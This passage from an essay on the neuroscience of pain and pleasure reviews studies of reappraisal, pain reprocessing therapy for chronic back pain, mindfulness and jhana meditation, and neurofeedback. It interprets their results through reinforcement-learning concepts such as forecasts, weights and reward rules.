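Woo and colleagues (2015) tested reappraisal on pain. They heated the left forearms of 33 volunteers in a brain scanner for 12.5 seconds at a time, at temperatures from 44.3 to 49.3 °C. For most of the session the volunteers just felt the heat and rated it. In one run they tried to make it hurt more by picturing their skin sizzling against glowing metal, and in another they tried to make it hurt less by concentrating on the pleasant part of the warmth, "like a blanket on a cold day", and imagining that their arm was going numb. Both runs used the same ten stimuli in the same order.

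Ratings rose by about 14 points when people imagined the heat as worse and fell by about 13 when they imagined it as milder. An extra degree of real heat added about 22 points, so imagination had about the same effect as heating or cooling the device by 0.6 °C.

The NPS rose by 2.41 units for each degree of heat. If imagination had affected the brain as real heat does, the NPS should have changed by about 1.5 units, but it changed by only 0.05. The margin of error allows for a change of roughly half the expected size, so the input may have changed a little, but probably not enough to explain most of the effect on ratings. Like reappraisal, placebo relief leaves the average NPS almost unchanged.

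Imagination did change activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation. This area became more active when people imagined the pain as milder and less active when they imagined it as worse, but it did not respond to the temperature. Higher activity there went with higher activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to assign value, which went with lower pain ratings. A statistical analysis supported a path from the instructions to the accumbens, then to the prefrontal area, then to the ratings. Reversing the order of the two brain areas gave no significant result. This kind of analysis cannot prove that the accumbens caused the relief. Heat and imagination did pass the test of separate modifiability, because each changed a brain system that the other did not.

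People also knew from the instructions which way their ratings ought to go, so some may have changed their answers without feeling any different. Woo and colleagues reply that the accumbens pathway is too closely involved in pain for its role to be dismissed as bias in the ratings. In earlier work, the connection between the same two areas predicted which patients' back pain would become chronic. This makes it more plausible that the volunteers' pain changed, but does not prove that it did. The experiment had no bodily measure, such as heart rate or sweating, to compare with the ratings.

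Part of the effect may also be distraction, because the mental effort of concentrating on any thought may leave less capacity for processing pain. In *The dynamics of pain reappraisal*, the brain's response to pain weakened at both early and late stages of processing, whether people were trying to increase the pain or reduce it. Only activity in the left insula differed between the two. However, mental effort cannot explain why ratings in Woo's experiment moved in opposite directions, because both tasks required it.

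### Wanting money, cigarettes and food

People can also use reappraisal to control desire. Most experiments on this measure the response to a cue, such as a picture of food, and that response could weaken without changing the pleasure of eating. Only a change in the response to the reward itself would be direct evidence about the basic reward function.

Delgado, Gillis and Phelps (2008), in *Regulating the expectation of reward via cognitive strategies*, taught volunteers that a cue could lead to money. When the volunteers used a mental strategy to control their reaction to the cue, the striatum responded less. Their skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating when a person is aroused, also fell. Both changes were in the response to the cue, so they concern the expectation of money. Money is also a poor test of basic reward because people have to learn its value.

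Hedy Kober and colleagues (2010) studied craving in smokers. *Regulation of Craving* describes the method, in which participants see pictures of a substance and think about either the immediate pleasure of using it or the long-term harm. Thinking about the harm reduced the smokers' craving for cigarettes and food by about a third, according to Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings*. Activity rose in the prefrontal cortex and fell in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens.

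Here too, the response to a cue changed. The smokers reported how much they wanted what was in the picture, but nobody measured whether they enjoyed a cigarette or a meal less. How much smokers want something doesn't reliably show how much they enjoy it, because cues can still trigger craving after a drug has stopped being rewarding.

When the smokers thought about lung disease, they may still have expected a cigarette to be as pleasant as before, but given more weight to a forecast of illness. That would make the cigarette less attractive overall without changing the reward function or either forecast.

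*Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals* (Gu, Kirk and colleagues, 2013) came closer to testing the reward itself. Volunteers played an investment game in which two signals could influence their next investment: reward prediction errors, which depend on the payoff a player actually gets, and fictive signals, which depend on what the player could have earned by choosing differently. Reappraisal weakened the influence of the fictive signals but not of the prediction errors. If reappraisal had made the money itself less rewarding, the prediction errors would probably have lost some influence too. The result is evidence against a change in reward, although it comes from a single money game.

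Any study that did find a weaker response to a reward would have to rule out mental effort as the cause. In *Striatal responsiveness to reward under threat‐of‐shock and working memory load*, 23 adults played for money while doing an easy or a hard memory task. The participants had not reinterpreted anything, yet the hard task reduced the response of the accumbens when the reward arrived. It did not reduce the response while they waited for the reward.

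### Unlearning chronic back pain

The effects on heat and craving appeared while people were following an instruction, so they provide little evidence about lasting change. A better test is pain reprocessing therapy, which is meant for people whose back pain persists without an injury that explains it. *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care* (Ashar, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors cannot identify a definite cause in the body in about 85% of chronic back pain cases.

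The therapy assumes that such pain is a false alarm that sustains itself. A patient who believes that their back is damaged interprets harmless sensations as dangerous, which makes them painful. The pain then seems to confirm the damage. The patient also avoids bending and lifting, so never learns that these movements are safe. A physician and a therapist present evidence that the pain comes from the brain. The therapist then guides the patient through feared movements while the patient attends to the sensations and reinterprets them as harmless. The sessions also deal with stress and difficult emotions, so the therapy involves more than reappraisal.

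Ashar and colleagues randomly assigned 151 adults with back pain that had lasted an average of ten years to one of three groups. Fifty had a one-hour video consultation with a physician and eight hours of therapy over four weeks. Another 51 got a single injection of salt water in the back, which they knew was a placebo, and watched two videos about how placebos can help even when people know what they are. The remaining 50 continued their usual care. *Brain Retraining Yields Lasting Relief of Chronic Back Pain* (2025) gives the results five years later, when 113 participants responded. Pain scores in the table run from 0 to 10, and "nearly pain-free" means a score of 0 or 1. The five-year averages are statistically adjusted.

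| | Therapy | Placebo injection | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain before treatment | 4.22 | 4.16 | 3.91 |
| Average pain after treatment | 1.18 | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Average pain at one year | 1.51 | 2.79 | 3.00 |
| Average pain at five years | 1.93 | 3.19 | 2.60 |
| Nearly pain-free after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| Nearly pain-free at five years | 55% | 26% | 36% |

The therapy group still had less pain after five years, but its advantage over usual care had shrunk from about two points to 0.67 (p = 0.04). This may be partly because the researchers gave the usual-care group a workbook on chronic pain and access to a self-help website after the first set of results. The five-year percentages leave out people who did not respond to the follow-up. If all of them still had pain, the proportions would be 42% for therapy, 20% for placebo and 26% for usual care.

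The researchers also scanned participants while a device pressed on their backs at four intensities. After the therapy, the same pressures hurt less. On a 100-point scale, pain fell 13 points more than with the placebo and about 20 points more than with usual care. Activity fell in the anterior midcingulate and anterior prefrontal cortex compared with the placebo group, and in the left anterior insula compared with usual care. These changes were small, and some were not statistically significant after correction for searching the whole brain.

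They also don't show where the relief began. In an interview for *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds* (Behounek, 2026), Ashar says that the spinal cord amplifies signals from the body in people with chronic pain. The therapy might reduce that amplification, which would be an input change, or it might change only how the brain interprets the signal.

### False alarms and true ones

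A good critic should unlearn false alarms. Suppose that bending carries an immediate penalty of 1 because the patient's back is stiff, and that the critic predicts a further penalty of 6 from injury. If the patient bends several times without injury, the predicted penalty falls towards 0 and the total falls from 7 towards 1, even though the reward function has not changed.

A hand on a hot stove is different because the damage is real, so more experience would only confirm the prediction of harm. To make the burn acceptable, learning would have to weaken the signal, reduce the weight given to heat, or change the rule that makes burns bad. Success with chronic back pain is therefore not evidence that people can learn not to mind an injury.

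This argument depends on the pain being a false alarm, which is partly a clinical judgement. Twenty patients in the therapy group already had spinal scans, and every scan showed at least one abnormality. The trial's physician judged that none of these abnormalities were causing the pain. The patients' recovery supports that judgement but does not prove it, because a treatment could also relieve pain that had a physical cause.

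In the therapy group, patients who became less afraid that pain meant injury tended to get more relief (r = 0.44). An early drop in this fear statistically explained part of the later relief, as the theory predicts. But early relief also explained part of the later drop in fear, so the analysis doesn't show which came first. *I don't have chronic back pain anymore* (Tankha, Lumley and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 32 of the treated patients and also proposed that reappraisal and reduced fear caused the relief. The interviews are weak evidence for this because the therapists had taught the patients the same explanation.

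### Did the patients just expect to get better?

The patients knew which treatment they were getting. The therapy group had about nine hours with enthusiastic experts, while the placebo group had an injection they knew was salt water. Therapy patients may have hoped for more improvement, or been more reluctant to disappoint the staff. Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in such treatments. Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* reports that one founded a pain psychology centre and another sells books about mind-body conditions.

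The placebo group partly addresses this concern, because the injection did help at first. *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging* (Ashar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that it reduced pain more than usual care did after one month. The therapy therefore outperformed a treatment that already benefited from expectation and a sympathetic doctor. Politeness alone also seems unlikely to keep pain ratings low for five years. However, the therapy group received more attention and stronger promises, which may also have contributed.

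Expectation is also difficult to separate from the therapy itself, because the therapy tries to teach patients to stop expecting damage. A fair comparison would need a treatment that convinced patients just as strongly that they would recover, without changing their beliefs about damage. Ashar told Behounek that the control group could be improved, and that a new trial addresses this but has not yet been published.

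The benefit will probably be smaller in ordinary clinics. A much larger trial tested cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to manage pain by changing thoughts and habits, in 2,331 patients with severe, disabling pain (*Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain* (2025)). After three months, pain had fallen by at least 30% in 32% of patients who worked with a health coach, 27% who used an online programme and 21% who had usual care (epocrates, *Telehealth and online CBT improved outcomes in chronic pain*). Ashar's patients had milder pain and saw specialists in the method, so the two trials are not directly comparable. Still, other therapists need to replicate a result as large as 66% against 10%.

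### Forecasts, weights and rules

Woo's data give some evidence that reappraisal changes a prediction rather than a weight. In the earlier heat example, halving the weight lowers the immediate cost by 4 when the sensor reads 4 and by 8 when it reads 8, so a lower weight helps more with severe heat than with mild heat. A better prediction can lower both costs by the same amount. In the experiment, the effect of imagination did not grow with temperature. It was about 14 points across all temperatures and 11 points above 48 °C.

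This pattern fits a change in prediction better than a change in weight. It also counts against a new rule that treats each degree of heat as less bad. However, people would have produced the same pattern if they had moved every rating up or down to follow the instructions, and equal steps on a rating scale may not match equal differences in discomfort.

The reward experiments changed either the prediction of a reward or the weight given to competing predictions. A change in prediction also best explains the relief from back pain, perhaps together with a reduction in spinal amplification. The relief lasted for five years without further sessions, but it could still depend on the patients' new belief about their pain rather than on a new rule, because the belief lasted too. The treated patients were still less afraid of movement and still more likely to attribute their pain to the mind or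 brain.

*Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain*, a 2026 analysis of the same trial, found that the therapy also made quiet sounds less unpleasant than the placebo did, although the result was borderline. A corrected belief about the spine would not obviously change how a sound feels, so if the finding holds up, the therapy may also have reduced a general sensitivity to unpleasant stimuli, which would be a change in input or weight.

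## Meditation, pain and self-produced pleasure

Patients in pain reprocessing therapy replace a frightening interpretation of their pain with a harmless one. Many meditators instead try not to interpret their pain at all. They notice an ache in the knee as pressure, heat or throbbing, and let any worry about it pass.

In focused attention, the meditator concentrates on one thing, usually the breath, and returns to it whenever the mind wanders. In open monitoring, the meditator attends to whatever comes up, such as a sound, an itch or a memory, without choosing or judging. Most pain experiments teach mindfulness, which combines attention to the breath with this non-judging attitude. Jhana is a series of states of deep absorption that some practitioners reach through sustained concentration and describe as intensely joyful.

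### Mindfulness against a sham cream and a sham meditation

People who take up meditation usually expect it to help, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the practice from the effect of the expectation. Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues (2015) used two placebos to do this in *Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms Than Placebo*. They randomly assigned 75 healthy volunteers to mindfulness, a placebo cream, a sham meditation or listening to a book. Each group had four sessions on four days.

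*Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* reports that the mindfulness group first focused on the feeling of breath at the tip of the nose, then on the full flow of the breath and other bodily sensations, and spent the last two sessions practising with little instruction. The cream was petroleum jelly, but the experimenters called it lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and secretly lowered the heat after applying it. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief*, a review from Zeidan's group, describes the sham meditation, which volunteers believed was mindfulness training. They sat with their eyes closed and were told to take a deep breath every two or three minutes "as we sit here in meditation", but nobody taught them how to attend to the breath.

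All three treatments reduced pain more than the book did, and mindfulness reduced it most. Mindfulness clearly reduced unpleasantness more than the cream did (p < 0.001). The evidence was weaker that it reduced intensity more than the cream did, or either rating more than the sham meditation did (p = 0.030 to 0.043). Relief in the sham group was associated with slower breathing but not with any significant change in brain activity.

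*Disentangling self from pain* (Riegner, Posey and colleagues, 2023) reports a second trial in the same research programme. Twenty volunteers learned mindfulness and 20 listened to a book. In the scanner, a probe repeatedly heated the calf to 49 °C for ten seconds. The mindfulness group rested for the first half of the scan and meditated for the second. Meditating lowered their ratings of pain intensity by 32% and of unpleasantness by 33%.

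While they were still resting, though, the trained volunteers had no advantage. The book group had become more used to the heat since the first session than the meditators had. Eighty minutes of training apparently gave people a way to reduce pain, but didn't change how the heat felt when they weren't meditating. If training had changed the rule that determines how painful heat is, it should have lowered the resting ratings too.

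Meditation also seems to work differently from reappraisal. In Woo's experiment, higher activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was associated with less pain, but in Riegner's, the people with the most relief showed the largest drop in activity there. Relief was also associated with weaker coupling between the thalamus, which relays signals from the body, and the precuneus, a region involved in thinking about oneself. Riegner and colleagues suggest that meditators stop treating the sensation as something that concerns them personally. They infer this from the regions' usual roles, and they had wrongly predicted that relief would be associated with stronger coupling between the thalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex, when it was associated with weaker coupling.

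### A fall in the Neurologic Pain Signature

Placebos barely change the NPS, so if meditation lowers it, some of the relief probably begins closer to the incoming signal. A lower NPS would also be harder to dismiss as politeness, because volunteers who want to please the staff can change their pain ratings much more easily than they can change a brain pattern.

*Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate distinct multivariate neural signatures to reduce pain* (Riegner and colleagues, 2024) applied the NPS and SIIPS to 115 people from two trials. Mindfulness had been taught to 37 of them and sham meditation to 20, while 19 had received the cream and 39 had listened to a book. Mindfulness lowered the NPS and a third pattern that tracks negative emotion. The cream lowered only SIIPS. The funder's summary, NCCIH's *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce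 Pain*, reports that sham meditation raised SIIPS and mindfulness left it unchanged. An earlier conference poster on the same analysis, *Mindfulness-Meditation effects on fMRI Pain Signatures of Nociception, Negative Affect, and Placebo* (Riegner, Dean and colleagues), reported that pain intensity fell by an average of 32% during mindfulness and unpleasantness by 40%.

The two trials were the 75-person and 40-person experiments already described, so the signature results are a reanalysis of old data rather than a replication. Nineteen people are also too few to establish that a cream has no effect on the NPS, although the much larger placebo studies suggest the same. The contrast is not absolute even in those studies, since people who had more relief in the ones Spisak and colleagues pooled tended to have a lower NPS.

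Slow breathing could produce a misleading fall in any of these brain patterns, because they are all measured through blood flow or blood oxygen. It changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which changes blood flow in the brain. This is less of a concern here because the sham group also breathed more slowly and their NPS did not fall.

Attention is a more serious rival explanation, because someone concentrating on the breath is not concentrating on the heat on their calf. *Nature exposure induces analgesic effects by acting on nociception-related neural processing* found that nature scenes also lowered the NPS and reported pain, compared with urban and indoor scenes. The short trainings may therefore have taught people a good way to direct attention. That would still be a real change in the input, but it would be temporary and wouldn't require anything specific to mindfulness.

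### Eight weeks and many years

*Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* (Wielgosz et al., 2022) tested mindfulness-based stress reduction, an eight-week course used in clinics that teaches attention to the breath and body while sitting, walking and doing yoga. The study compared it with a health course of the same length and structure, where people walked for fitness instead of awareness, and with a waiting list. The final analysis included 28 people from the mindfulness course, 32 from the health course and 31 from the waiting list. Before and after the eight weeks, each person received painful heat and harmless warmth on the wrist.

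The NPS fell more after the mindfulness course than after the health course (d = −0.43), but this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.050), and the difference from the waiting list did not (p = 0.096). The ratings are harder to reconcile with a successful treatment, because unpleasantness fell about as much after the health course as after the mindfulness course, even though the health group's NPS, if anything, rose slightly. Whatever lowered the NPS in the mindfulness group evidently did not add to the relief they reported.

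*Can You Feel the Burn?*, a comment on the study, also describes it as surprising that the signature tied to intensity fell while rated intensity did not, and notes that the trial's registration had not predicted the direction of any effect. The figures for SIIPS are also inconsistent, since the study's abstract reports a small fall compared with the health course (d = −0.37) but the detailed results give −0.01.

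Wielgosz and colleagues also tested 30 people who had meditated for at least three years, kept up a daily practice and attended several intensive retreats. These meditators reported much less pain than newcomers did, but neither signature differed between the two groups. The table compares the three lengths of training. "Lower" means lower than in the comparison group.

| Training | Comparison | Intensity | Unpleasantness | NPS | SIIPS |
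|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short sessions | Book listening | Lower | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
| Eight-week course | Health course | No difference | No difference | Lower (d = −0.43) | No difference (d = −0.01) |
| Three years or more | Newcomers | Lower (d = −0.54) | Lower (d = −1.05) | No difference | No difference |

Wielgosz and colleagues propose that beginners weaken the sensory signal by deliberately directing attention, and that long practice gradually shifts the effect to how people evaluate the signal. The pattern fits this proposal, but the rows differ in more than the amount of practice. The volunteers in the short trainings were meditating during the heat, whereas the task Wielgosz and colleagues describe includes no instruction to meditate. Each row also covers different people. A better test would follow the same people from their first lesson through years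 of practice, scanning them at rest and while meditating.

Within the experienced group, people with more hours on retreat had lower SIIPS responses. The paper reports a correlation of −0.65, but that figure matches its regression coefficient, and the test statistic implies a correlation of about −0.41. Hours of daily practice at home showed no such relationship. Retreats may train people more thoroughly, or people who cope well with discomfort may go on more retreats.

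### Conflicting results on opioids

Zeidan's group also tested whether meditation relies on the body's own opioids. Volunteers meditated during painful heat while receiving either the opioid blocker naloxone or salt water. McGraw's *Study: Mindful Meditation Provides Opioid-Free Pain Relief* reports that pain fell by 21% in those who meditated with salt water. Naloxone did not reverse the relief. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Mindfulness Meditation Provides Opioid-Free Pain Relief, Study Finds* (2016) contrasted this with the placebo response, which does use opioids. *Attention to breath sensations does not engage endogenous opioids to reduce pain* (2020) describes a further trial that reached the same conclusion about the breathing component alone.

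Another laboratory disagreed, concluding that naloxone had reversed the relief from mindfulness. It had given the same people naloxone on one occasion and salt water on another, and applied ten seconds of painful cold each time. In *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief*, Zeidan's group objects that pain still fell by 19% with naloxone, against 25% with salt water, and that the other laboratory never directly compared the two figures. The objection is sound, but we would also expect relief to fall from 25% to 19% if opioids produced about a quarter of it, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for opioids.

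The other laboratory had argued that how much opioids matter depends on experience. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* describes a trial with 32 experienced meditators, whose pain relief unexpectedly increased under naloxone. Zeidan's group suggests that they tried harder to compensate for the drug, but this is a guess.

A difference between men and women might explain some of the disagreement. *The role of endogenous opioids in mindfulness and sham mindfulness-meditation* (Khatib, Dean and Oliva, 2023) tested 59 people with chronic low back pain, and naloxone again failed to block the relief, according to a summary by AMRA, a mindfulness research association. *Self-regulated analgesia in males but not females is mediated by endogenous opioids* (Dean, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) pooled two naloxone trials with 98 people and analyzed men and women separately.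 Naloxone reversed the relief in men but not in women, according to *Pandora's Box*, a short journal note on the study.

If this finding holds up, a trial that averages over both sexes could easily miss the effect in men. But the finding comes from a pooled analysis, and the participants practised sham meditation as well as mindfulness, so opioids may be involved in self-produced relief in general, not just in mindfulness. Naloxone therefore no longer clearly distinguishes meditation from placebo. The trials do support the claim that at least some people can relieve their own pain without opioids.

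### Strong pain that bothers people less

Pain's intensity is how strong the sensation is, and its unpleasantness is how much it bothers the person. The two can differ, just as a smoke alarm is equally loud in a drill and in a fire but much less upsetting when everybody knows it is a drill. Intensity and unpleasantness fell together in Riegner's beginners, but in experienced meditators unpleasantness often falls more than intensity.

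On a 20-point scale, the long-term meditators in the study by Wielgosz and colleagues rated the heat 1.6 points less intense and 3.6 points less unpleasant than newcomers did. Other experiments found a larger gap between the effects on intensity and unpleasantness. In one, 17 practitioners of Vipassana, a Buddhist form of mindfulness, received brief electric shocks. Practising mindfulness reduced the unpleasantness by 22% and their anxiety beforehand by 29%, but did not significantly reduce the intensity. Brain activity rose in areas that process the sensation and fell in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which usually becomes more active when people deliberately control their reactions.

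The effect on pain may depend on the style of meditation. In an experiment with Tibetan Buddhist practitioners who had each meditated for over 10,000 hours, focused attention reduced pain intensity about as much in the experts as in people who had practised for a week, but a more open style reduced unpleasantness more in the experts. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* describes a later study with a similar result: during open meditation, practitioners found pain less unpleasant than novices did but no less intense. The best predictor was cognitive defusion, the habit of treating a thought such as "I can't bear this" as a passing thought rather than a fact.

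*Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, a review of brain-imaging studies, concluded that practitioners' emotional response to pain falls, while reductions in intensity are less consistent. In one study where intensity did differ, 13 Zen practitioners who were not meditating at the time needed heat averaging 49.9 °C to report the same level of pain that 13 other people reported at 47.9 °C.

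This split helps show which of the four places changed. Rated intensity is a rough guide to the signal reaching the reward function, and unpleasantness is closer to the penalty that comes out, so a fall in unpleasantness alone points to the forecast, the weight or the rule. One small study examined the signal more directly by measuring the nociceptive flexion reflex, a spinal reflex that pulls a limb away from a painful shock without needing a command from the brain. Eleven experienced meditators felt less pain than 51 other people but had similar reflexes, so the signal had apparently reached the spinal cord at its usual strength.

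Several results support the forecast explanation. The Tibetan practitioners had less activity in the anterior insula just before the heat arrived, and more experienced practitioners tended to show larger reductions. In a study that used painful laser pulses, experienced meditators showed weaker brain responses while waiting for the pulse, even though they were not meditating. A person who does not brace for something terrible while waiting has less dread to add to the pain.

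All of these experiments compare people who chose to meditate for years with people who did not. Hours of sitting still can hurt, so people who mind pain least may be the most likely to continue. The groups were also small, with 13 to 17 practitioners in three of the imaging studies. In addition, long-term meditators know that meditation is supposed to help with pain. *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation* reports a randomised trial that tried to remove that expectation. The teachers avoided the word "pain" throughout the training, and mindfulness did not increase how much pain people could tolerate. Tolerance is a different measure from a pain rating, but the result suggests that the benefit may depend on knowing that the practice is meant to help.

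### Pleasure without an external reward

Jhana meditation raises the same question about pleasure. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* describes it as a technique more than 2,000 years old in which practitioners pass through successive states of absorption. Practitioners report that the outside world dims, inner speech fades, their sense of where their body ends changes, and their attention settles firmly on its object. They also report great joy, although they have not eaten, won anything or taken a drug.

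The first brain recording of these states was of a single experienced meditator. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) used fMRI and EEG and found changes in 11 brain regions soon after the meditator entered jhana. They linked the joy to activity in the cortex and in a reward system, and described the meditator as stimulating that system from within.

A single case can show that such a state is possible, but not how common it is or whether most practitioners reach it in the same way. Activity in the reward system is also only indirect evidence of ecstasy, since the nucleus accumbens became more active when Woo's volunteers imagined milder heat too. The meditator's own report is still the main evidence that the state was pleasant.

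Later researchers have used 7-tesla scanners, which have more than twice the field strength of the machines used by Riegner's and Wielgosz's groups. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* used one to scan a single practitioner repeatedly. Repeated scans can show whether the same brain pattern returns each time a person enters jhana, but not whether other people share it. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) combine 7-tesla imaging with neurophenomenology, which matches brain activity to detailed first-person accounts.

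To test whether jhana engages the reward system as food or money does, researchers could scan the same practitioners while they receive an ordinary reward, recall a very happy memory, and practice jhana. This comparison would help more than a sharper brain image. People can also learn to raise activity in dopamine regions using live feedback, so researchers need to measure the experience of joy separately from control over a reward region.

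### Why practitioners still eat dinner

An agent that can produce its own reward seems to have little reason to do anything else. Engineers call it wireheading when an agent gets reward by acting on the reward signal or its source. People who learn jhana do not usually seem to stop eating, working or seeing friends. But monks and nuns do give up many pursuits, and brain-imaging studies would probably miss people who have withdrawn from the world, because they are unlikely to volunteer. Following people from before they learn jhana until several years afterwards would give much better evidence of whether they lose interest in other things.

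The simplest explanation is that jhana may take too much effort to replace easier pleasures, since it requires long training and quiet surroundings. This probably explains why beginners carry on with their lives. It is a weaker explanation for experts, because Hagerty's meditator showed changes in brain activity promptly after entering the state. If effort were the main obstacle, people should spend more time in jhana as they get better at it.

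Another explanation is that the other drives stay active. Suppose jhana adds 6 to a person's total reward, and hunger subtracts 2 for every hour since the last meal. After four hours, hunger subtracts 8 and the total is -2, so dinner becomes the better choice even though jhana is still just as pleasant. This can happen with a fixed reward function, as long as it contains more than one drive. The weakness of this explanation is that awareness of the outside world dims in jhana. If awareness of hunger dims too, a practitioner might be slow to notice it, and the amount it subtracts could stay small for much longer.

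A third possibility is that practitioners like jhana very much without strongly wanting to repeat it, just as the rats without dopamine liked sugar water without wanting it much. Traditional accounts partly fit this, since they describe the excited joy of the early stages giving way to calm, and treat the calm as progress. But people trained in a tradition that warns against craving might be reluctant to report it. Measuring how much money practitioners would pay, or how much boredom they would endure, for another session would be more revealing than asking whether they crave one.

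Practitioners can also foresee that neglecting everything else would lose them a job or hurt their children, and this expectation can outweigh the pleasure available now. This explanation requires the fewest new assumptions about psychology, and it applies equally to people who could spend every day drinking but don't. It cannot explain why foresight restrains meditators so reliably when it often fails to restrain people with addictions, unless jhana also creates less wanting. Continuing drives, foresight and weak wanting could all contribute, but the imaging studies of jhana cannot show how much each one does.

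### Changes that last beyond the practice

For beginners, the evidence favours an input change that lasts while they meditate. Their NPS falls, they feel relief during practice, and their resting pain improves no more than that of people who listen to a book. The eight-week course gives weaker support because its borderline fall in the NPS came with no extra relief.

The results from experienced meditators come closer to showing a rule change than those from any of the placebo or reappraisal studies. Some meditators felt less pain even while they were not meditating, with no difference in the NPS or in a spinal reflex. This meets part of the standard for a rule change, because the early signal looks normal and the relief does not need deliberate effort. But years of practice could also make a changed forecast or weight habitual. For example, a meditator may stop dreading pain without deciding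 to. Meditators' brain responses before a painful stimulus were weaker, so a changed forecast is the most likely explanation, perhaps with a lower weight on pain as well.

A habitual weight and a new rule would be hard to distinguish even in a good long-term study. Researchers could try making pain useful again, for instance by giving practitioners a task in which they must react quickly to small increases in heat to avoid a burn. If the weight is flexible, it should rise to suit the task and make the heat more unpleasant, whereas if the rule has changed, the heat should feel as mild as before.

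A change in the reward function's input best fits jhana. Holding a match under a thermostat turns the heating off without changing the set temperature. Similarly, a meditator who concentrates until joy appears may be giving an unchanged reward function an unusual signal from inside the body. A mistaken prediction of reward is less likely, because a critic would soon learn to stop predicting a reward that never came. A new reward rule is possible, but it would have to make an ordinary breath pleasant outside absorption too, and practitioners describe the joy as part of jhana itself.

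## Biofeedback and training the brain's reward signals

Biofeedback measures a signal that people cannot feel, such as the activity of a small region of the midbrain, and displays it so that they can practise controlling it. Meditators can practise easing pain without such a display because they can feel whether it is working. Biofeedback grew partly out of experiments whose results the original researcher could not reproduce.

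In the 1960s, many psychologists believed that rewards could train the muscles, but that the heart and gut could learn only by association, as when a dog salivates at the sound of a bell. The American psychologist Neal Miller thought that rewards could train these organs too. According to *Biofeedback and Self-Regulation*, a history on a website about Miller's work, thirsty dogs had already learned to increase or decrease their salivation to earn water. The dogs might have done this by shifting their posture, so Miller paralysed rats with curare, a drug that stops the muscles but has little effect on heart rate. Whenever a rat's heart rate changed in the chosen direction, the rat received rewarding brain stimulation.

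The rats seemed to learn quickly. The Society for Neuroscience's obituary *Neal Elgar Miller* reports twenty studies from Miller's laboratory between 1966 and 1974, which extended the result to blood pressure, urine output and gut contractions. Other laboratories reported the same effect in the early 1970s. The effect then disappeared, and Miller's group ran another 2,040 rats without discovering what had made the first experiments work. Barry Dworkin and Miller acknowledged the failure in print in 1986, and Miller concluded that "visceral learning remains an open question". Twenty studies and some outside support were not enough to establish the effect, so a single striking result from a brain scanner deserves caution.

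Human patients had more success. Some people paralyzed by gunshot wounds had such low blood pressure that they fainted when they sat up. By watching a magnified reading of their blood pressure, they learned to raise it with emotional, often sexual, thoughts. Such thoughts normally raise blood pressure, so the patients were using an existing connection, and the display helped them find the thoughts that worked.

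### How the feedback loop works

Neurofeedback is biofeedback that uses brain activity. In the fMRI version, a computer shows the activity of a chosen brain region as something simple, such as the height of a bar. The person tries a thought, watches the bar, and keeps or drops the thought depending on the result. The fMRI signal takes several seconds to respond, so the person has to wait to see the effect of each thought.

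*Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) explains this as ordinary trial-and-error learning in which the feedback acts as a reward. Suppose a person expects the bar to reach 2, imagines a holiday and sees it reach 5. The difference of +3 makes them more likely to imagine the holiday again and raises their expectation. After several repetitions they expect 5 and get 5, so the difference is 0 and they learn nothing more from the feedback.

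The bar is rewarding only because the person has agreed to raise it. Someone can therefore learn to control a brain region, just as they can learn to play darts, without any change in their basic reward function.

### Training a region involved in pain

In 2005, Christopher deCharms and colleagues used neurofeedback to train the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that helps regulate pain. Eight healthy volunteers practised raising and lowering its activity in a single session. When they did so, the pain they felt from a hot probe changed. Eight patients with chronic pain also had the training, and reported less pain afterwards.

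*Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, a systematic review, describes the comparison groups, in which 28 healthy people went through similar procedures without valid feedback from the cingulate. Some saw a recording of another person's brain activity, and others saw live activity from a different part of their own brain. These groups did not gain the same control over pain. This is a good test because a false display can raise the same expectations as a real one.

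The comparison for the patients was much weaker. The comparison group had only four people, so one person's bad day could noticeably change the average. They also received biofeedback from the body instead of the brain, which may have seemed less impressive than watching their own brain activity live.

Later evidence is limited. The review found only five studies of fMRI neurofeedback for pain by 2020, including the one by deCharms. *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia* reports a double-blind trial in people with lasting nerve pain after shingles, in which six of the eight patients in the treatment group learned to control the cingulate area. *fMRI Brain Decoding and Its Applications in Brain–Computer Interface* reports that the treatment group's pain fell and that the comparison group trained a different part of the cingulate. But *Cortical networks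 underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI* states that effects on pain perception "could not be consistently replicated". Some people may well be able to relieve pain this way, but the studies are too few and too small to show how often it works.

Controlling the cingulate is also different from controlling pain. Rance, Ruttorf and colleagues (2014), in *Neurofeedback of the difference in activation of the anterior cingulate cortex*, trained ten healthy people who were receiving painful electric shocks. The participants learned to make the cingulate area more active than the posterior insula, which also responds to pain, and to do the reverse. If people can change the difference in activity between two pain-related areas, a change in either one is an unreliable guide to how much they hurt.

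### A machine that learned to reduce pain

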